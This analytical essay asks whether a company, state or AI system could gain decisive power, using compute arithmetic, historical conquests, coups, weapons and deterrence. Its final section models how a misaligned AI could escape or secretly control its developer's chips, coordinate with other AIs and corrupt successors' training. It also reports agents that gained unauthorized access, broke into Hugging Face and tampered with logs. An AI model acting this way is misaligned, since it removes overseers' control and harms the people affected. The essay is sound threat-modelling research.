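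The rivals would also have strong AI of their own if progress is gradual. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that AI would improve through many small innovations spread across many organizations. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a very capable AI is easier to build than the real thing, so someone will build it first. That version would already give its users almost as much economic growth and military capability as the very capable AI would. The first very capable AI would therefore enter a world that slightly weaker AIs had already changed.

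Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that a slow transition gives competitors time to catch up, and that commercial developers would probably license their systems widely, which would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now. Chan and colleagues also think the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, and cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. But that estimate can't include models that developers keep to themselves.

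Rivals also own most of the world's factories, power stations and weapons. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy, so a company would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of them and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its stock would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought first estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, overtaking the rest of the world would take more than eight years, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI would be much better after a software-only acceleration. It still considers it unlikely that a single company would outgrow the world, though "strikingly plausible".

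### How long a lead would match everyone else

An M of about 8 lets a leader with 11% of the world's chips match everyone else only if both sides use the same fraction of their chips against each other. Suppose instead that the leader uses a fraction a of its chips for the contest, and everyone else uses a fraction b of theirs. The leader matches them when

$$M = \frac{1-s}{s}\times\frac{b}{a}$$

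The table shows how far behind the leader's algorithms everyone else would have to be, for three rates of improvement.

| Compute used for the contest | M needed | Lead at 3x a year | At 10x | At 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 25%, others 50% | 16 | 30 months | 15 months | 4.8 months |
| The same fraction on both sides | 8.1 | 23 months | 11 months | 3.6 months |
| Leader 50%, others 12.5% | 2.0 | 8 months | 3.7 months | 1.2 months |
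| Leader 50%, others 5% | 0.8 | none | none | none |

In the last row, the leader has no advantage in algorithms but still has more AI workers in the contest than everyone else combined. That is plausible early in a conflict, because most of the world's chips are busy with other work and their owners may not know that a contest has begun. Once the owners noticed, they could move towards the first row within days, if they controlled their chips and agreed on how to use them.

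A leader could also win with less than half of the effective compute by concentrating on a few targets. For example, an attack on one ministry's network only has to beat that network's defenders.

Reaching half wouldn't guarantee victory either. A leader whose algorithms improved 1,000-fold a year would match everyone else combined within four months, and in that time it could design many weapons but build few. M also doesn't measure how good the leader's soldiers or missiles are.

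### Whether a few months' lead is enough

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader doesn't have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He assumed that AI would transform the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast, and put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

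Kokotajlo argues that 30 years was an enormous lead in the industrial era. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent. A project could get that far ahead by using every public discovery while keeping its own discoveries secret. He doesn't expect spying to speed up as much as research, and notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to make a bomb.

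But Germany in 1939 had aircraft, tanks and factories that had taken years to build, as well as better ideas. If progress were fast enough to produce 30 years' worth of ideas in four months, an AI developer with a four-month lead would have those ideas but little of the equipment.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo identified a different mistake himself. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 90 more ideas than its nearest rival, which gains 30 a year. The project is three years ahead. If the rival then gains 300 a year, the same 90 ideas put the project less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 900 secret ideas, which is difficult if most new ideas are public.

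If the projects learned nothing from each other, the leader would stay ahead by the same amount of time, like the first of two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The more the projects learn from each other, the more the lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up.

After this correction, Kokotajlo no longer stood by his original argument, but he still thought a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year transition could probably gain a decisive advantage. He doesn't derive the 30% figure. But if the five big developers each spend half their compute on research, OpenAI's 11% of the world's chips gives it about 28% of their combined research compute. So a company could come close to Kokotajlo's 30% with a small share of the world's chips, as long as research progress follows research compute.

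He also doubted that rivals could form a coalition to share AI research, because progress depended on a few talented people talking face to face. That obstacle would be smaller once AI systems did the research, since developers could exchange code, data and trained models, though they would still have to trust each other with these.

Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major world power could pull far enough ahead technologically to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting the United States.

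### Conquests by small forces

Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes three sixteenth-century Iberian commanders as examples of small groups taking control of large ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, took ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

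Kokotajlo argues that better technology alone can't explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because Spaniards and Portuguese had done this kind of thing before and their opponents hadn't. AI might likewise give a small group both better advice and better weapons.

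Cortés won with a large army, however. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, about 98% of the troops on his side were native allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs, yet the Spaniards ended up in charge. The conquest is therefore poor evidence that a small share of the resources can defeat a large one, but better evidence that a small group can gain control of other people's resources, which is what matters for a leader with 11% of the world's chips. The surviving accounts also need care, because Spanish writers had reason to play down what their allies contributed. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that these writers presented the conquest as a just war and the native population as childlike.

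Disease also helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. In Peru an epidemic, probably also smallpox, is thought to have killed the emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war. Before reading detailed histories, Kokotajlo predicted in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that disease had helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native troops and starting that war.

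How much this weakens the precedent depends on what an epidemic does to a state. If it had cut Aztec strength by 90%, a force a thousandth of the Aztecs' original size would still have faced odds of a hundred to one. But an epidemic that kills commanders and officials can leave a state unable to use its remaining soldiers. An AI leader couldn't count on such luck, although it might try to cause similar disorder with cyberattacks.

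Albuquerque's case doesn't depend on disease, but he achieved less. He seized ports that his ships could supply and defend, and never ruled a large inland empire. His attack on Aden in 1513 failed, so Portugal couldn't close the Red Sea route to its competitors.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his examples selectively, and points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But similar expeditions failed elsewhere. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. In Chile, the Mapuche drove the Spanish out of much of their territory and kept their independence until the nineteenth century. Japan faced much stronger Western navies in the 1850s, and its government modernized the army and economy before anyone could conquer it. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history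 hadn't changed his overall opinion.

A closer parallel for an AI company is the British East India Company. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers against some 50,000. Clive had secretly made a deal with Mir Jafar, who commanded a large part of the opposing army and kept his troops out of the battle. By 1765 the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for its later wars. An AI developer might similarly use a captured government's budget to buy chips.

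### Gaining control of a state

Taking over a government usually requires help from many people, any of whom can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that superhuman AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that a government later relies on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking or planning. Davidson et al. think similar dynamics could let someone take over the world.

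Chan and colleagues describe related dangers, including the use of secret AI systems to persuade key decision-makers. They add that automating important state functions could, over time, reduce the human cooperation needed to seize power.

A coup could change the compute arithmetic completely. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A group that controlled the American government and could command all of those chips would need an M of only

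$$\frac{1-0.72}{0.72} \approx 0.39$$

to match everyone else. It would have more effective compute than the rest of the world even if its algorithms were less than half as efficient, and it wouldn't have bought a single chip. This is an upper limit on what it would gain, because company managers and engineers could refuse to cooperate, and foreign suppliers could stop delivering chips and the machines that make them.

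The group would still need some compute to carry out the coup, but only a share of the relevant compute in one country. Its advantage would shrink if the army, the courts and the opposition all had access to AI nearly as good. Access matters more than the total number of chips, because a model that only one faction can use is dangerous even if it runs on a small part of the country's compute.

After a coup, the new rulers would still face the rest of the world. Forethought considers whether one country could become dominant by economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. It assumes that AI makes a country's growth rate rise with its output, which gives

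$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

Y₀ is the country's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and don't trade. When the larger bloc's output reaches infinity in the formula, the smaller bloc's output has only tripled. Real growth would stop at some physical limit, but the larger bloc could be far ahead by then.

If the other countries trade with one another, they grow as a single economy. The United States has about 25% of world output, so a bloc of everyone else would outgrow it. Forethought therefore puts the threshold at half of world output, though a country could start with far less and still reach it. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

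The biggest obstacle is that other countries copy technology. Forethought gives the example of American AI teaching German workers how to build robots in German factories. Both sides would gain, but the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making a profitable sale. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. It thinks a group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort.

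A commenter on the forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months. Once AI systems did all the sensitive work, there would be no employees to leak secrets and no jobs for human spies to take. But the commenter adds that this holds only if nobody attacks the nation or imposes a very strong trade embargo, and a small nation that seemed about to outgrow everyone else would have trouble meeting that condition.

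### A single winning weapon

A leader wouldn't need to outgrow its rivals if it invented a weapon that made them helpless. Mowshowitz's candidates include advanced drone swarms, new forms of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyber weapons. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes a large enough lead would allow total domination, and proposes checking separately how plausible each route to it is.

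The atomic bomb is the obvious case to check, since the United States was the only country that had it from 1945 to 1949. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The bomb was decisive or nearly decisive against Japan, but Japan was already losing the war. American leaders might have done better against the Soviet Union by waiting for more bombs, and they had about four years before the first Soviet test.

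A winning weapon would now have to prevent nuclear retaliation by several countries. Suppose a leader had to disable 100 targets, such as submarines, mobile launchers and command posts, and had an independent 99% chance of success with each. It would disable all 100 only about 37% of the time. A flaw shared by many targets, such as a fault in their communications, could make the odds much better, but the leader couldn't safely test the attack. It could try to persuade its rivals that the attack would succeed, but a rival that doubted this could refuse to give in.

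New weapons also take time to build. Kokotajlo cites the wooden fleets of 1850, which armored steamships made obsolete about a decade later. France launched the first ocean-going armored warship, *Gloire*, in 1859. Britain launched the stronger *Warrior* the following year, because it already had the shipyards. Decisive software could spread much faster than ships, which makes cyber weapons the best candidates for a leader with few factories. But defenders can copy software quickly too, and AI that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. Chan and colleagues note that a lead in technologies that favor defense could improve stability.

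Historical cases can't rule out a weapon that nobody has thought of yet. A leader could also combine several advantages, such as better intelligence, hacking and persuasion, none of which would be decisive on its own.

### Rivals that act first

Rival governments may act before they know whether a weapon works. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a form of deterrence in which no major power dares to pursue a dominant lead, because each knows that the others can sabotage its AI projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war that would destroy both. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing an emerging situation, not recommending attacks.

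*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate. A state might start by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's models, and in an extreme case destroy the rival's data centers or chip supply chain. It might do this because it fears that the rival will become dominant or lose control of its AI. If the threat of sabotage worked, states would restrain their own projects and no one would have to carry it out.

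A government can threaten to attack a leader's data centers even if it has little AI compute of its own. A leader with 60% of the world's chips would still be vulnerable if those chips were in a few dozen large buildings that depended on power lines. The more compute decisive power requires, the better this deterrence should work, because a state can't easily hide gigawatts of data centers. If a small, well-hidden fleet of chips were enough, rivals might not know what to attack.

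Rivals may not be able to respond in time. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their AI research without outsiders noticing. In the fastest column of the table above, a leader with 11% of the chips would match everyone else's effective compute in one to five months. Within that time, a rival's intelligence agencies would have to notice the acceleration, convince their government that it was dangerous, and agree on a response. Rivals that expected to be too late might strike early, on weak evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments clarify in advance whether and how they would deter such an acceleration.

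Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued. A delay of a few months could matter more when the leader is only a few months ahead, if the rival used the time to catch up.

This deterrence works mainly between states. China might threaten an American data center, but Anthropic can't lawfully sabotage OpenAI. An American company pulling ahead of its domestic rivals has more to fear from its own government, which can stop it with laws, police or an order to hand over its models.

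### When the actor is an AI system

The leader's own AI system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and might seek power against the developer's wishes. Such a system wouldn't own any chips or have its own bank account, but it would already be running on its developer's compute.

If the system escaped and rented 10,000 H100s, it would pay about $240 million a year at October's transaction prices. It would have about 0.06% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, so it would need an M of about 1,600 to match everyone else. If it instead stayed inside its developer and secretly controlled all of the developer's chips, it could have 11% and need an M of 8. Escaping would protect the system from its developer but leave it with far less compute, unless it could break into other data centers and use their chips.

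The argument that rivals can use their own AI for defense also becomes weaker, because it assumes that the rivals' systems are loyal to them. In the discussion of his *Review*, Kokotajlo imagined powerful AI systems forming a new coalition to overturn the human order. If the systems of all five big American developers did this, they would run on about 38% of the world's compute, and an M of 1.6 would be enough to match the rest. Splitting chips among developers protects people better from a human leader than from AI systems that cooperate across companies. But the systems might have conflicting aims and might not be able to trust each other. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a world with many AI systems to be less vulnerable to one of them suddenly turning against its makers.

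A developer can lawfully own factories, sign contracts and hire guards, but a misaligned system would have to do these things through people who didn't know what it was, or whom it had bribed, persuaded or threatened. It would also need people to keep its power stations and chips working until it had robots that could. However, it wouldn't need to please investors as a company does, and it might be able to wait.

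A threat to retaliate against cities might do little to deter an AI system with no population to protect, but the system would still need data centers, which people can switch off or destroy. Governments that would otherwise compete might cooperate against it, provided they recognized the danger in time. A system whose only goal was to avoid being shut down would need far less power than it would need to dominate the world, and one that wasn't trying to survive could cause a catastrophe without being able to rule.

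Some evidence suggests that AI systems can act together outside their limits. Chan and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access, and broke into Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Because they were working on a test, the incident doesn't show that they wanted power, but it weakens any plan that relies on keeping copies of the same system apart. Chan and colleagues also worry that misaligned systems could secretly corrupt the training of their successors, which would let them influence the next model without controlling more chips.
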